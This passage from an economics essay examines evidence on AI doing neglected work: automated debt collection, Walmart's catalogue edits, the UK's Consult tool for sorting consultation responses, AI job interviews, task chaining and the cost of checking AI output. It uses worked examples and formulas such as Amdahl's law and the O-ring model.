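| 360 | about 5 | 0.7 |

By day 5 of the randomised trial, automated callers had collected about a quarter less than human callers. Human callers then made up most of the difference within days, but never all of it. For small debts, the gap narrowed after the first month, probably because human callers had largely given up by then, while automated callers kept calling almost twice a day for a year. The day 2 figure for small debts understates the difference between automated and human callers, because automated callers also handled about 80% of the debts just above 300 yuan that day.

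Human callers phoned more often, but this explains only a small part of the gap. In the first call that a borrower answered, the automated caller was 21 percentage points less likely to get a promise to pay. Borrowers who promised a machine were also 20 points less likely to have paid by the end of the day than those who promised a person. Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less bound by a promise to a machine. The long-run gap was only about 2 points for borrowers with good credit scores, who may mostly have needed a reminder.

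The automated calls also affected payments that were not yet due. Among borrowers called only by people, 60% missed their next monthly payment, and the rate was 2.3 percentage points higher among those first called by a machine. Twelve months later, the difference was still 1.3 points. To test whether any weak first call has the same effect, Choi and colleagues looked at first calls made on weekends or by inexperienced staff. These also brought in less money at first, but the shortfall disappeared within days. The test isn't conclusive, since even the inexperienced callers were much better than the machine.

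A lender that evaluated each call only by the debt involved would miss this cost. It belongs in k, the expected cost of review and error, and could easily exceed the rest of k when the debt is small and the customer is worth keeping.

Because human callers cost more, Choi and colleagues also compared the results after subtracting callers' pay. In the first ten days, the fixed part of that pay is 1.157 yuan per minute on the phone. A typical 47-second call therefore costs about 0.9 yuan, which is 4.5% of a 20-yuan payment but less than 0.1% of a 1,000-yuan one. After subtracting pay, the automated callers matched people on debts around 300 yuan after about eight months. On larger debts they still did slightly worse when cases were weighted by size. The calculation leaves out the cost of hiring, training and managing staff, which would improve the automated callers' relative results, and the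 cost of developing the software, which would worsen them.

All of these results compare the machine with a person, so they supply only the first bracket of the sum above. The lender does not leave a random group of small debts uncalled, so nobody can tell from its records what borrowers would have paid after only the text messages and app notifications that everyone gets on the first day. Choi and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Roll and Moulton in which automated reminders reduced serious delinquency, so calling is probably better than not calling. The lender could measure the difference at very little cost by not calling a few thousand of the borrowers who owe the least for a month.

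The records also don't show whether the lender would have phoned these borrowers without automated callers. It may have chosen the 300-yuan threshold because small debts weren't worth a human caller's time, but it also used automated callers on large debts that were worth its staff's time. Phoning small debtors is therefore at best partly new work.

Debts of up to 300 yuan are also a small part of the business. They make up about 5% of the cases, and since the average case has 6,474 yuan of principal outstanding, they account for less than 0.25% of the total principal.

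### Would a newer voice do better?

The automated callers in this study date from when such systems matched answers to a script. The lender upgraded them five times. The biggest improvement raised collections over the first five days by 3 percentage points, but the gain largely disappeared once people took over on day 6, because the better machine had already collected the money that was easiest to get. The upgrade did not measurably reduce later missed payments.

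Current language models can hold a much freer conversation. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) reports a field experiment in hiring in which applicants interviewed by an AI voice agent were 12% more likely to get a job offer. That result may not carry over to debt collection, because answering interview questions is in the applicant's interest, while repaying a debt costs the borrower money.

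Nobody appears to have published a trial that measures repayments with the newer automated voices, but researchers have tested how language models handle the conversations. *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the models conceded more than human negotiators did, which would be expensive for a lender that let them set repayment terms. The researchers then added separate modules to plan the negotiation and judge the decisions.

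*Everyone is unique* (2026) presents DebtGPT, an agent trained to recover money while giving the borrower a decent experience. Another language model scored that experience. On 200 sample dialogues, about 73% of its scores fell within one standard deviation of those from five human judges, who agreed with one another only moderately. A high score shows that the conversation reads well, but the borrower may still not pay.

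A debt collector must confirm that it is speaking to the debtor before it mentions the debt, and must then identify itself and the creditor, state the amount and avoid prohibited language. Each creditor turns these rules into its own procedure and keeps revising it. In *Following the Flow the Law Requires*, Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn (2026) trained a fairly small model on 2,506 conversations from 297 randomly varied procedures, and tested it in Thai on four procedures it had not encountered. The agent speaks only sentences from an approved catalogue.

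This could lower the fixed cost for lenders with few small debts, because the same model could follow a new creditor's procedure without new training. It also removes much of the freedom that distinguishes a language model from the Chinese lender's scripts, so there is less reason to expect the model to persuade people better than the scripts do.

Borrowers' feelings about machines may also change more slowly than the technology. *AI in Debt Collection* (Goetze, Clajus and Stricker, 2026) describes an experiment with 3,514 people in eleven European countries that compared reactions to human and AI collectors, not actual repayments. If borrowers pay less because they know they are talking to a machine, a more natural voice will help only as long as they can't tell. Choi and colleagues raise the worse possibility that people will come to assume every caller is a machine and cooperate less with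 all of them.

### Walmart's product catalogue

In August 2024 Doug McMillon, then Walmart's chief executive, told investors that Walmart had used several large language models to add or improve over 850 million items of catalogue data. He said that finishing the work in the same time without generative AI would have taken "nearly 100 times the current headcount" (Modern Retail, 2024). According to Constellation Research, he said the catalogue affects how customers find products and how Walmart stores stock and delivers orders.

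Walmart's use of language models to make 850 million changes to its product listings is the clearest published example of them doing work on a scale that no firm would pay people for. Walmart would not have multiplied its staff by 100 for this work, so most of the changes would not have happened. Some of the most valuable ones would have been made anyway, since people would presumably have started with the products that sell best.

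McMillon's comparison describes what the work would have cost, which is a poor guide to what it was worth. If an employee needed 30 seconds for each piece of data, at $30 an hour, each piece would cost 25 cents and the whole job $212.5 million. Walmart could have hired people to do the job if it had thought it was worth that much, so the changes were probably worth less than 25 cents each on average. They could have been worth a tenth of a cent each, or $850,000 in total.

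Walmart could measure the effect on sales by improving a random half of its listings and comparing the two halves, as online shops routinely do with changes to their pages. It would also need to know how many of the changes were wrong. An error rate of 1% would put 8.5 million mistakes into the catalogue. A wrong colour leads to a return, but a wrong list of ingredients could make a customer ill.

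In Walmart's *Morgan Stanley Technology, Media & Telecom Conference 2026* (2026), Daniel Danker, who runs AI at the company, told investors that efficiency is easier to plan than growth because a company only has to look at what it already does. This is one reason firms tend to measure the gains from new work badly. Danker added that Walmart had wanted to do some things for customers for many years but had lacked the technology. These things have no old cost to compare with, so a manager who wants to measure the gain has to run an experiment.

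### Randomised trials at an online retailer

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and Zhang, 2025) reports experiments on millions of shoppers and products at a large cross-border retail platform. In 2023 and 2024, the platform added generative AI to seven parts of its business, including customer service, matching shoppers with products, advertising and services for sellers. In each case, it compared a random group that got the AI version with one that did not.

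Sales rose in most of the seven, by up to 16.3%, and in some the effect was too small to detect. Return rates and customer ratings did not get worse, which suggests that the AI did not raise sales simply by getting people to buy things they didn't want.

The effect was larger where the AI added more to what the platform was already doing. This fits the idea that AI helps most with neglected tasks. If a firm already has a good system or enough staff, a model can only do the same job a little better or more cheaply. But even a mediocre answer helps a shopper whose question would otherwise have gone unanswered.

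The control groups make this much stronger evidence than Walmart's figures. The results still mix new work with improvements to old work, since the seven processes started from different points. The rise in sales also overstates the gain. If the platform keeps 10 cents of each extra dollar, a 16.3% rise in sales is worth 1.63% of the original sales, and the platform must pay for the model and its upkeep from that. The trials measured short-term effects, so they would have missed slow damage like that done by the Chinese lender's calls to later payments.

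### Which cases meet the standard

| Case | Was the task undone before? | What the firm compared the results with |
|---|---|---|
| Walmart's small suppliers | Yes, for most of them | No control group |
| Small debts at the Chinese lender | Unclear | Human callers |
| Walmart's catalogue | Mostly | An estimate of the staff it would have needed |
| Seven processes at the online retailer | Varied between them | A random group without the AI |

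The software is in use in all four cases, but none fully meets the standard. The retailer's trials come closest because they compare the new process with what the firm did before, which in some of the seven trials may have been very little. Walmart's negotiations are the best evidence that firms leave profitable tasks undone for lack of staff, but they give only a rough idea of the profit.

In each of these tasks, one firm has thousands or millions of similar cases, so the fixed cost per case is tiny. A mistake in one case costs little and is often reversible. The firm can also make the necessary judgements in advance, by listing acceptable trades or saying what a good product listing contains.

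The automated callers did worst on the larger debts, where they had to persuade reluctant people to pay. Walmart's suppliers, by contrast, were offered a trade, and many had never had the chance to ask the company for anything. Borrowers with good credit were more like the suppliers because they mostly needed reminding, and the automated callers did nearly as well with them as human callers did.

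## Why a faster step does not always make a faster process

Most office work is one step in a longer process, and somebody needs its output before they can carry on. A model that speeds up one step may save much less time than its speed suggests, because the other steps take as long as before. Walmart's chatbot negotiations with small suppliers were an exception. Nobody at Walmart was waiting for the result, so it hardly mattered whether a deal took 11 days or 30.

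### Three kinds of speedup

Suppose an insurer takes 20 working days to settle a claim, including 3 days for a clerk to read the documents. A model that reads the documents in a minute makes that step more than a thousand times faster, but the customer still waits 17 days, so the process is only 1.18 times as fast (20/17). The insurer also needs to pay the right amount to people who have had a loss. If the model misreads documents more often than the clerk did, the insurer will settle claims sooner but pay the wrong amount more often.

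If a step takes up a share p of the total time and becomes s times faster, then:

speedup of the process = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors can speed up a program only up to a limit. For the insurer, p is 0.15.

| Share of the total time the step takes | Step twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Step takes no time |
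|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.08 | 1.16 | 1.18 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10 |

When the step is short, making it ten times faster brings nearly all the possible gain. The insurer has little reason to pay more for a model that reads a thousand times faster than the clerk rather than ten times faster.

The formula applies only if the steps follow one another and the model adds no new ones. If the clerk reads the documents while the insurer waits a week for a surveyor's report, faster reading saves the customer no time. If a manager now has to check what the model read and doesn't get to it for two days, the claim takes 19 days and the speedup is 1.05. If the delay is four days, the process is slower than it was with the clerk.

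Elapsed time also differs from working time. The clerk may have spent only 40 minutes of those three days reading, while the file sat on the desk for the rest. In that case, the model saves the customer three days but the insurer only $20 in pay.

### Fifty thousand responses about water

The British government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some bring in more than 100,000 responses, according to *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025). Usually a team reads some of the responses, lists the recurring themes, then reads every response and records which themes it mentions. The Incubator for AI, a team of engineers inside the government, built a tool called Consult to do most of this. Consult proposes a list of themes, officials edit it, and a language model then matches each response to the themes.

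In 2025, the Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the regulation of water companies in England and Wales, used an AI tool called Consult to sort over 50,000 responses. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, the sorting took about two hours and cost £240, and experts needed 22 hours to check the results. The model cost about half a penny per response, and checking took about 1.6 seconds per response.

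Nobody can read a response and judge its themes in 1.6 seconds. In a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, where officials checked every answer, Makinson and colleagues measured a median of 23 seconds per answer. If 22 hours is the experts' combined working time, they could have checked about 3,400 responses at that pace, or 7% of the total. The Independent Water Commission (2025) confirms that the comparison between the tool and human reviewers used a sample.

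A sample of that size can show how often the tool is wrong overall, to within about two percentage points. It can also reveal systematic mistakes. On one question in the Scottish consultation, a single theme accounted for 84 of the 148 labels that reviewers removed, so somebody who noticed this early could have rewritten that theme's description. But a sample can't show which of the other 46,600 responses have the wrong label. That is a serious problem for an official trying to find the one letter that reports a crime, though it matters little if the official only wants to know roughly how many people mentioned sewage.

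The speed of the step depends almost entirely on how many responses are checked. Checking all 50,000 at 23 seconds each would take about 320 hours, about 13 times the 24 hours the government reported for the whole job.

Checking also cost more than running the model. The government values 75,000 days of manual analysis at £20 million, or £267 a day, so the 22 hours of checking cost about £730, three times the £240 for inference. The Incubator for AI's *Consult* reports that early tests suggested the tool would be 400 times cheaper than existing methods, which cost up to £100,000 per consultation. That is about the ratio of £100,000 to £240. Including the cost of checking lowers the ratio to about 100, and people still have to agree on the themes and write the report.

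### How much sooner the water review finished

The UK government says Consult helped speed up its decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator. The call for evidence closed on 23 April 2025, and the Commission's summary of responses is dated 21 July, about 60 working days later. Sorting and checking the responses took at most three of those days.

The gain depends on what the Commission would have done without the tool. If ten officials had sorted 50,000 responses by hand, at an assumed minute each, they would have needed about ten working days. The process would have taken up to 70 days instead of 60, so the tool made it at most about 1.17 times as fast. If other staff were busy with other work during those ten days, the saving could have been zero.

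Others were probably busy, because the tool did not handle the most demanding submissions. Policy experts individually read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and environmental groups. Of the 50,114 responses, 48,345 (96%) came through four campaigns run by groups such as Surfers Against Sewage, which used their own surveys or templates. Two of the campaigns, with 4,146 responses, did not follow the Commission's questions, so the Commission considered those responses separately.

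The tool may also have done some work that people would have skipped. Officials sometimes analyse only a sample of the responses to a large consultation, according to the Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025), which describes a similar tool. If the Commission would have sampled the campaign responses, reading the rest was new work, but its only benefit was an exact count instead of a good estimate.

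The Department for Transport is more optimistic about its own consultations. It estimates that its tool saves 50–70% of the total cost and time of responding to a medium-sized consultation, a speedup of 2 to 3.3. This is consistent with the formula, because the department says manual analysis typically takes over half of the consultation budget. Some costs remain however fast the tool is, including reviewing the themes, writing the report and managing the project.

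In Scotland, the remaining work was also the harder part. Officials found editing the list of themes mentally demanding and slow. Consult rarely recognised when a response fell outside the list. It used the label "Other" 47 times, while reviewers used it 793 times, although some of the reviewers' uses were mistakes or marked negative responses that fitted nowhere else. According to the UK government's *Innovation and prototyping*, Consult has supported 38 live consultations in ten departments, and the government plans to offer it to all central departments from 2027.

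### Measuring agreement with people

The government reported that Consult agreed with at least one of two groups of experts almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. The gap doesn't show that Consult is more reliable than people, because Consult could match either group, while each group could match only the other.

A third group of people would have the same advantage. If it agreed with each of the other two groups on 55% of the responses, and all three agreed on 30%, it would match at least one of the others on 55 + 55 − 30 = 80% of the responses, even though it was no better than they were.

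The F1 score allows a fairer comparison. Suppose a reviewer thinks a response mentions themes A, B and C, and the tool finds only A and B. Everything the tool found was right, so its precision is 1. It found two themes out of three, so its recall is 2/3. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here the F1 score is 0.8. A perfect match scores 1, and a response where the reviewer and the tool have no theme in common scores 0. Evaluators average the scores across responses. Swapping the reviewer and the tool swaps precision and recall but leaves F1 the same, so the score also works for comparing two people when nobody knows which of them is right.

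On the water responses, Consult scored 0.79 against one group of experts and 0.82 against the other, while the groups scored 0.74 against each other. The tool was about as close to each group as the groups were to each other, or a little closer, which is a much smaller lead than 83% against 55%.

| Evaluation | Tool against people | People against each other |
|---|---|---|
| Consult, Scottish cosmetic procedures | 0.76 | 0.81, in an earlier evaluation |
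| Consult, water | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Consult, disability benefits | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Consult, campaign responses on disability benefits, two reviewers each | 0.46 and 0.42 | 0.48 |
| The same campaign, one reviewer each | 0.86 | |
| Transport tool, people working without seeing its answers | 0.75 | |
| Transport tool, people correcting its answers | 0.93 | |

These scores depend a good deal on how the evaluators set up the comparison. The Department for Transport's tool scored 0.75 when people had labelled the responses independently and 0.93 when they started from its labels and changed the ones they disagreed with. The questions differed between the two tests, so not all of the gap comes from seeing the tool's labels first. But a reviewer who sees boxes already ticked can finish faster by leaving them alone, and reviewers in the Scottish and benefits evaluations saw Consult's answers.

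The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) also compares scores from two different stages. Two reviewers checked each response in the first stage, and one did in the second. Between the stages, experts gave further feedback on the list of themes. A clearer list would raise the tool's score, which may partly explain why the score for campaign responses rose from below 0.5 to 0.86. The low first-stage scores are relevant to the water review because nearly all its responses came from campaigns, although those campaigns asked different questions.

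Officials mostly use the ranking of themes, which changed less than the individual labels when reviewers corrected the tool. In the benefits consultation, themes moved by half a place on average. But on the Scottish question with the fewest themes, Consult ranked theme A first with 318 mentions and theme B second with 277, while the corrected counts were 329 for B and 250 for A. An official relying on the uncorrected ranking would have wrongly reported A as the public's main concern.

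### Interviews by machine

In Jabarian and Henkel's AI interview experiment, the interview step got faster and the hiring process got slower, but the firm still ended up with more staff. This is the best available evidence that the speed of a step, the speed of the whole process and the result for the firm don't always improve together, because the researchers assigned applicants at random and followed them into the job.

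The experiment randomised 67,056 applications to PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European firms. An AI voice agent was assigned 40,103 applications, human recruiters were assigned 13,557, and the remaining applicants could choose between the two. The AI agent told applicants that it was an AI and followed the same interview guide as the recruiters, covering up to 14 topics. Every applicant who finished the interview was invited to take a language and reasoning test. A human recruiter then reviewed the recording, the transcript and the test scores and decided whether to offer a job.

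*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) reports that, in the 2026 version of the study, applicants who got the AI interviewer received 12% more offers and were 18% more likely to start the job and 18% more likely to stay at least a month. In an August 2025 draft with the same sample, the share of applicants who received an offer rose from 8.7% to 9.7%, and the share still employed after a month rose from 4.6% to 5.4%. The people hired were no less productive.

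The draft also reports how long each stage took for applicants who applied remotely and went on to start the job.

| Stage | Human interviewer, median (mean) days | AI interviewer, median (mean) days |
|---|---|---|
| Application to interview | 0.51 (1.93) | 0.32 (0.56) |
| Interview to decision | 2.58 (6.14) | 6.69 (11.46) |
| Offer to first day at work | 12.00 (11.59) | 12.00 (12.69) |
| Whole process | 19.00 (19.67) | 22.00 (24.71) |

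On average, applicants got their interview more than three times as fast with the AI, because it was available at any hour. They then waited almost twice as long for a decision, and the whole process took five days longer. That five-day difference is on the edge of statistical significance, so the process may have been about as fast as before.

Press reports turned this into a claim about effort. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* said recruiters needed about twice as long to review the notes from AI interviews. That figure almost certainly comes from the time between interview and decision, 11.46 days against 6.14, which is mostly waiting. A recruiter can spend ten minutes on a file that has waited 11 days. Recruiters may not have caused all of the wait, since applicants still had to take the test after the interview.

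The draft estimates that an interview in a low-wage country costs $2.48 with a recruiter and $1.30 with the AI, so a firm would recover a $10,000 set-up fee after about 8,500 interviews. This leaves out any extra time for review. If $2.48 pays for about 15 minutes of a recruiter's time, seven extra minutes of review per AI interview would cancel the saving.

Jabarian and Henkel explain the delay as a queue that moved from scheduling interviews to reviewing them. Queues can lengthen suddenly. In the simplest model, where files arrive at random and take varying amounts of time, a file spends an average of 1/(μ − λ) days with a reviewer who can handle μ files a day and receives λ. A recruiter who can handle 10 files a day and receives 8 keeps each one for half a day on average. If faster interviews raise the number received to 9.5, the average rises to two days. Because nearly a fifth more work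 can quadruple the time each file takes, a firm that automates one step often has to add people to the next.

Using AI interviews also added a handover. A recruiter who conducts an interview has an opinion by the end of it, but one who reviews an AI interview has to start from the transcript. Recruiters also seemed to trust the AI interviews less, since they put less weight on them and more on the language test when making decisions.

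The firm still gained, because it wants staff who turn up and stay, and the AI interviews helped the recruiters find them. Half of the AI interviews covered ten or more topics, compared with a quarter of the human ones, and recruiters were more likely than the AI to reject an applicant partway through. The AI failed for technical reasons in 7% of interviews, and 5% of applicants refused to continue with it. All the applicants wanted entry-level customer service work and dealt with one company, so the results may not carry over to other jobs. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory position at that company after the study ended.

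### Letting the model do several steps in a row

If every handover between AI and a person takes time, a firm can save more by giving AI several adjacent steps and checking only the last. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model production this way in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*. In their model, a person can do a step by hand, do it with AI and check the output, or let AI do it and pass the output straight to the next AI step. They call a run of AI steps with one check at the end a chain.

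One example is a data scientist who defines a business question, finds the data, analyses it, writes a report and presents it. AI can do the three middle steps as a chain, and the data scientist checks only the report. Checking it takes the same effort however many steps come before it, but each additional step makes it more likely that something has gone wrong and the AI has to start again.

Suppose checking the final report takes 30 minutes and the AI gets each step right 90% of the time. If the AI does the analysis and the report, it succeeds 81% of the time, so the data scientist spends on average 30/0.81, or about 37 minutes, on checks before getting a good report. If the AI also finds the data, its success rate falls to 73% and the checking time rises to about 41 minutes. The data scientist might find the data in 15 minutes but need 20 minutes to check data that the AI found, so taken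 alone, that step should stay with the person. As part of the chain, giving the step to the AI adds about four minutes of checking and saves the 15-minute search, so the AI should do it.

The result reverses if the AI succeeds at finding data less than about 71% of the time, because adding the step then adds more than 15 minutes of repeated checks. Improving the AI's success rate from 50% to 70% therefore changes nothing for the data scientist, but another two points make the step worth handing over. This is why Demirer and colleagues expect productivity to rise in jumps, with long periods in which better models seem to make no difference.

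Chains also explain why AI can help one job much more than another even when it can do the same share of the tasks in each. A lecturer prepares background research, slides and examples in one block before the class, so AI can do them together. A tutor does similar tasks between listening to the student and diagnosing mistakes, so each would need its own request and its own check.

To test the theory, Demirer and colleagues combined a list of tasks in each occupation with Anthropic's records of which tasks people use its models for. They found that tasks done with AI tend to be next to each other in the order of work, that jobs whose AI-suitable tasks are scattered use less AI, and that a task is more likely to go to AI in occupations where the neighbouring tasks do too. These findings fit the theory, but a GPT model ordered the tasks in each occupation, and it might have put tasks together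 because they sound alike. Similar tasks would tend to go to AI together even if that saved no checks.

The theory depends on the final check catching mistakes from earlier steps. A data scientist who reads a well-written report may not notice that the AI used last year's sales figures. Consult has the same weakness, because a model can correctly sort 50,000 responses into a list of themes that leaves out an important one. The incubator's engineers therefore interrupted the chain so that officials could approve the themes before the sorting started, which made the process slower and probably more reliable.

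### Weak links

Economists have applied similar reasoning to the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, argue that tasks are "weak links", meaning that an unlimited amount of one task cannot make up for a shortage of another. In their model, output Y depends on the work done by machines, M, and by people, H:

Y^((σ−1)/σ) = M^((σ−1)/σ) + H^((σ−1)/σ)

σ measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other, and tasks are weak links when it is below 1. If σ is 0.5, the equation becomes 1/Y = 1/M + 1/H. This has the same form as adding up the time for two steps, so it gives the same ceiling as Amdahl's law. Suppose people earn two thirds of all income, which in this model makes H equal to 1.5Y. If machines became infinitely good at everything they already do, 1/M would fall to zero and output would rise by only 50%.

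To go beyond that, firms have to give machines more of the tasks that people do now. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, nearly all of their productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared, even if the machines of 1950 had kept improving at the usual rate. In their model, a firm switches when a machine and a person cost the same, so it gains nothing at first. The gain comes later, as the machine improves faster than the person would have.

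In their simulation, growth speeds up slowly for at least 75 years. Output is 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher by 2060. They describe the numbers as very preliminary, and they call their use of ChatGPT to estimate how much of each industry was automated in the past the weakest part of the work. Their model also keeps the set of tasks fixed and treats inventions as new ways of doing old tasks. Like Li and colleagues' estimates for computer vision, it leaves out the value of tasks that nobody did before.

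Errors in other steps can also limit the gain from improving one. In the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, the product is good only if every step is. If a process has five steps and each independently goes right 95% of the time, 77% of cases come out right. Making one step perfect raises this only to 81%.

In 2026 Gans and Goldfarb extended the O-ring model to automation and pointed out that the person can use the time saved to do the other steps better. Suppose a machine takes over one of the five steps and does it as well as the person did. If the person now gets each of the remaining four right 97% of the time, the share of good cases rises to 84%, which is more than perfecting a single step achieved. But if the machine gets its step right only 85% of the time, the share falls to 75%, because the extra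 care doesn't make up for the machine's errors. In Demirer and colleagues' model, errors do less harm because a failed attempt only has to be repeated.

The O-ring model also gives a reason to use cheap inference for checks that nobody does now. If an AI model read every finished case and sent back 80% of the faulty ones, and people then corrected them, the share of good cases would rise from 77% to about 95%. Customers would be better off even though the process would be slightly slower.

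## Checking the output and handling exceptions

If a task isn't worth a person's time, having a person check a model's work on it usually isn't either. For example, a company may leave its freight invoices unchecked because a clerk's time costs more than the result is worth. A model that checks them will sometimes be wrong, but the clerk's time costs just as much when reviewing the model's work.

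A full check can still pay if checking takes much less time than doing the task. A perfect freight check is worth $1.20 per invoice, and the model costs $0.30 per invoice in inference and fixed cost. A clerk would therefore have to review each output for under $0.90, or in less than 108 seconds. But the clerk can't tell whether the model was right to pass an invoice without comparing it with the agreed rates, which takes six minutes.

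### Reading only the flagged cases

If the clerk checked all 60,000 outputs at $3.00 each, the company would spend $180,000 on the clerk and $18,000 on the model to recover at most $72,000. It would lose at least $126,000, which is $18,000 more than it would lose if the clerk did the job without the model.

In the original example, the clerk reads only the 2,640 invoices that the model flags. The table shows what happens if each review takes half an hour instead of 12 minutes, as it might if the clerk has to find a delivery note or phone the carrier.

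| | Review costs $6 | Review costs $15 |
|---|---|---|
| Overcharges recovered | $57,600 | $57,600 |
| Inference and fixed cost | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| Review of 2,640 flagged invoices | $15,840 | $39,600 |
| Gain per year | $23,760 | $0 |

Reviewing flagged invoices pays because carriers overcharge on 55% of them, compared with 3% of all invoices. Each review recovers $21.82 on average, while checking an invoice that the model has passed would recover about 25 cents.

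Factories face the same choice with parts from suppliers. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* describes the statistician W. Edwards Deming's all-or-none rule. If inspecting a part costs k₁ and letting a defective one through costs k₂, the factory should inspect every part when the share of defective ones is above k₁/k₂, and none when it is below. For the clerk working without a model, k₁ is $3 and k₂ is $40, so the threshold is 7.5%, well above the 3% of invoices that are wrong. S&P Global reported that up to 25% of freight invoices needed correcting during the Covid-19 pandemic. At that rate, if each error cost $40, the clerk should have checked every invoice.

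Deming's rule assumes that a final test will catch every product with a defective part. Offices rarely have such a test, and a company that pays an overcharge may never find out.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated the use of AI to flag errors in SNAP, the American programme that helps poor households buy food. An experienced reviewer can double-check some cases before benefits go out. A statistical risk model can rank cases by how likely they are to contain an error, but the reviewer then has to search for it. A language model that reads the file could flag a specific discrepancy, such as wages that don't match a pay stub. The simulation allowed 5 minutes to check a flag and 10 minutes to search one part of a case. For states trying to get their error rate below 6%, reviewing by risk alone typically cost about seven times as much as combining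 flags with risk scores.

Some of that advantage comes from the assumptions that a reviewer had an 80% chance of correcting a flagged error and a 50% chance of correcting one by searching. Nobody has yet measured how well a model finds these errors in real files. Flags also can't reveal what the file doesn't contain, such as income from a job the applicant never mentioned. Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above 6%, 19 fell below it with flags alone, and 26 did with flags, risk scores and ordinary searches combined.

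### How much a worker chooses to check

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task by hand or hand it to AI, and who decides how carefully to check the result. The expected cost is:

(1 − d) × H + d × (M + V(s) + e × φ(s) × H)

Here d is the probability that the worker delegates the task, and s is the effort spent on checking, from 0 to 1. H is the cost of doing the task by hand, M the cost of having AI do it, and V(s) the cost of checking with effort s. The AI is wrong with probability e, and φ(s) is the chance that checking with effort s catches an error. The last term is therefore the cost of redoing by hand the cases where the worker caught an AI error.

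Suppose a task costs $3.00 by hand and $0.05 with a model that is wrong 10% of the time, and a $1.00 check catches 80% of the errors. Running the model, checking its output and redoing the caught errors by hand costs an average of 0.05 + 1.00 + 0.10 × 0.80 × 3.00, or $1.29 a case. A firm whose clerks already do the task would save more than half. If nobody does the task now and it is worth $1.20, the firm would lose 9 cents a case by starting to do it this way.

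In this model checking adds the following to the worker's payoff:

e × φ(s) × ((b + ℓ) × r − H) − V(s)

The worker gains b from a success and loses ℓ from a failure, and r is the chance of getting the task right by hand. For a neglected task, b is below H. If a wrong output does no harm beyond the missed benefit, ℓ is zero and the bracket is negative, so checking is never worthwhile, however little it costs. The formula assumes that the worker redoes every case where a check finds an error. A firm could instead discard the wrong output, which avoids the harm and costs only the check.

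The worker's best choice is always to do everything by hand, delegate without checking, or delegate and check. A small change in skill can make someone switch from one to another. Workers usually lose less from a mistake than their employer does, so some will skip checks that the employer would want, even if they still click "approve". Better AI can then make the work worse, because it leads people who are poor at checking to stop doing the task by hand.

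Huang and colleagues also show how to estimate these terms from data, using one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician got all 14 possible conditions right in 17 cases working alone and in 15 with the AI's help, while the AI alone did so in 14 cases. That implies the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors while spending 107 seconds a case on checking, compared with 173 seconds for a reading by hand. The 9% is based on a single extra correct case, so it is weak evidence of how well doctors check.

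### Why firms may skip the check

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the cost of automating a task falls as computing power grows, while the cost of verifying it depends on people:

cost to verify = w × t / S

In this formula, w is the verifier's pay, t is the time before anyone can know whether the output was right, and S is the verifier's experience. That time can range from milliseconds, for a programmer whose code doesn't compile, to years, for an investor in start-ups. Experience comes from doing the work, so automating routine tasks also reduces the supply of people who can check them.

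When automation is cheap and checking its output costs more than a firm is willing to spend, the firm has a reason to use the output unchecked, since it keeps the savings and other people bear part of the harm. The freight company, for example, could stop reviewing flags and send all 2,640 disputes straight to the carriers. It would save $15,840 a year, but the carriers' staff would have to answer 1,200 baseless complaints. This would work until the carriers began to ignore the company's disputes.

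Catalini and colleagues offer a theory without measurements, and the widening gap follows from their assumption that computing grows without limit while human experience doesn't. They also tie the budget for checking to what a task is worth, so a five-cent letter label counts as too expensive to verify, just like a risky engineering design, although a wrong label does almost no damage. The loss of experience is also a smaller worry for neglected tasks. Nobody at the freight company had ever checked the invoices, so it has no expert to lose, although it does have to train one.

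Their claim that liability raises the budget for checking is more persuasive, and SNAP is an example. The federal government used to pay the full cost of benefits, even when states made mistakes. Under a 2025 law, states with an error rate of 6% or more must pay at least 5% of that cost from October 2027. Chohlas-Wood found that the reviews needed to avoid the charge would generally cost far less than the charge.

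### Outputs that are cheap to check

Some outputs are easy to check even when they are hard to produce. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) defines a good automatic checker as one that accepts only true claims, uses far fewer resources than producing them, and still works when a system is trained to get past it. The paper finds such checkers only for computer-checked proofs, program execution and the rules of games.

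Office work has weaker equivalents. An ordinary program can confirm that the lines of an invoice add up to the total, that a supplier number exists, or that a quoted sentence appears in the contract. Similarly, Walmart's negotiating chatbot could agree only to trades that the buyers had approved. These checks cost almost nothing, but each catches only one kind of mistake, so a quoted sentence can pass the check and still be irrelevant.

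Routine work can be hard to check. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) treats how routine a task is and how easy it is to check as separate properties. Fixing an ordinary software bug is routine, and tests show whether the fix worked. Writing a standard report is also routine, but someone has to read each one to check it, so the human effort grows with the number of reports. Many neglected tasks, such as summarising contracts that nobody has time to read, are closer to report writing.

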